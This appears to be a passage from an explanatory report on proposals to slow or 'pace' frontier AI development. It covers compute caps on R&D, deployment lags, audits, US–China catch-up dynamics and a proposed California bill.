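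These results show the effects of suddenly losing a tool for a few weeks, not those of a permanent ban, and ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023. None of the studies measured the development of new models, which continued in California.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, which they called "pacing" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing means choosing the speed of progress rather than stopping it, as a pause would. He adds that nobody yet knows how pacing would work in practice.

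In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a sequence of steps (Amodei, 2026). He first committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which it could do alone. Limiting the rate of progress would require agreement among companies, and also government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

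Several of the more detailed plans for slowing AI would limit the computing power used for research and development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would be more effective and less harmful than taxing AI use, banning new data centres or pausing training runs for six months. During a pause, for example, researchers could keep testing better methods and then use them all at once when training resumed.

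*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify how each company divides its computing power. The paper's example company spends 64% of its computing power on improving capabilities. The paper estimates that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that cut would roughly halve the pace of software progress if labour stayed the same. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers, so it would lose less money than if it had to switch them off.

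A cap set as a percentage weakens as companies buy more chips. If total computing power grew fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on it, then after nearly 13 months a 15% share would be as much computing power as a 64% share was at the start. The forum post instead recommends a fixed limit on total R&D compute, which would not loosen this way.

Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a compute cap but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and delaying the use of new models has more lasting effects. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, warning that slower AI would also postpone economic and other benefits.

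### Can one company or country slow down alone?

If the leading AI company stopped, it would delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next company. The same applies to a country, provided that its rivals don't depend on its work. If China were seven months behind the United States and kept its present pace, it would catch up seven months after the United States stopped completely, or 14 months after the United States halved its pace.

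China's AI progress may depend heavily on American work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore think the right question is how the gap between the two countries would change if the United States slowed down, not how many months China is behind. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own work.

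If losing distillation would add only three to six months to their lag, as the DeepSeek researchers estimate, they can develop a good deal without American models. But the estimate may cover only the next release or two, and without distillation they could still learn from published American research and use American chips.

Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow down because it has nine times as much computing power as China. If five equal companies shared the American total, each would still have almost twice as much as all of China. As AI takes over more research, that computing power would also let the United States run more AI researchers. His argument depends on effective export controls, so a government that wanted to slow its own companies safely would have a reason to enforce the chip rules more strictly.

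No country has yet capped the computing power its companies use for AI research and development, and no two rivals have agreed to slow AI down and let inspectors check. Inspectors could easily find large data centres, but they couldn't tell from outside whether the computers were running experiments or serving customers, so they would need access to company records. California may provide the first legal test of such a cap. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a state senator introduced the bill in December 2026. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and delay their use of new models for that research, starting in April 2027.
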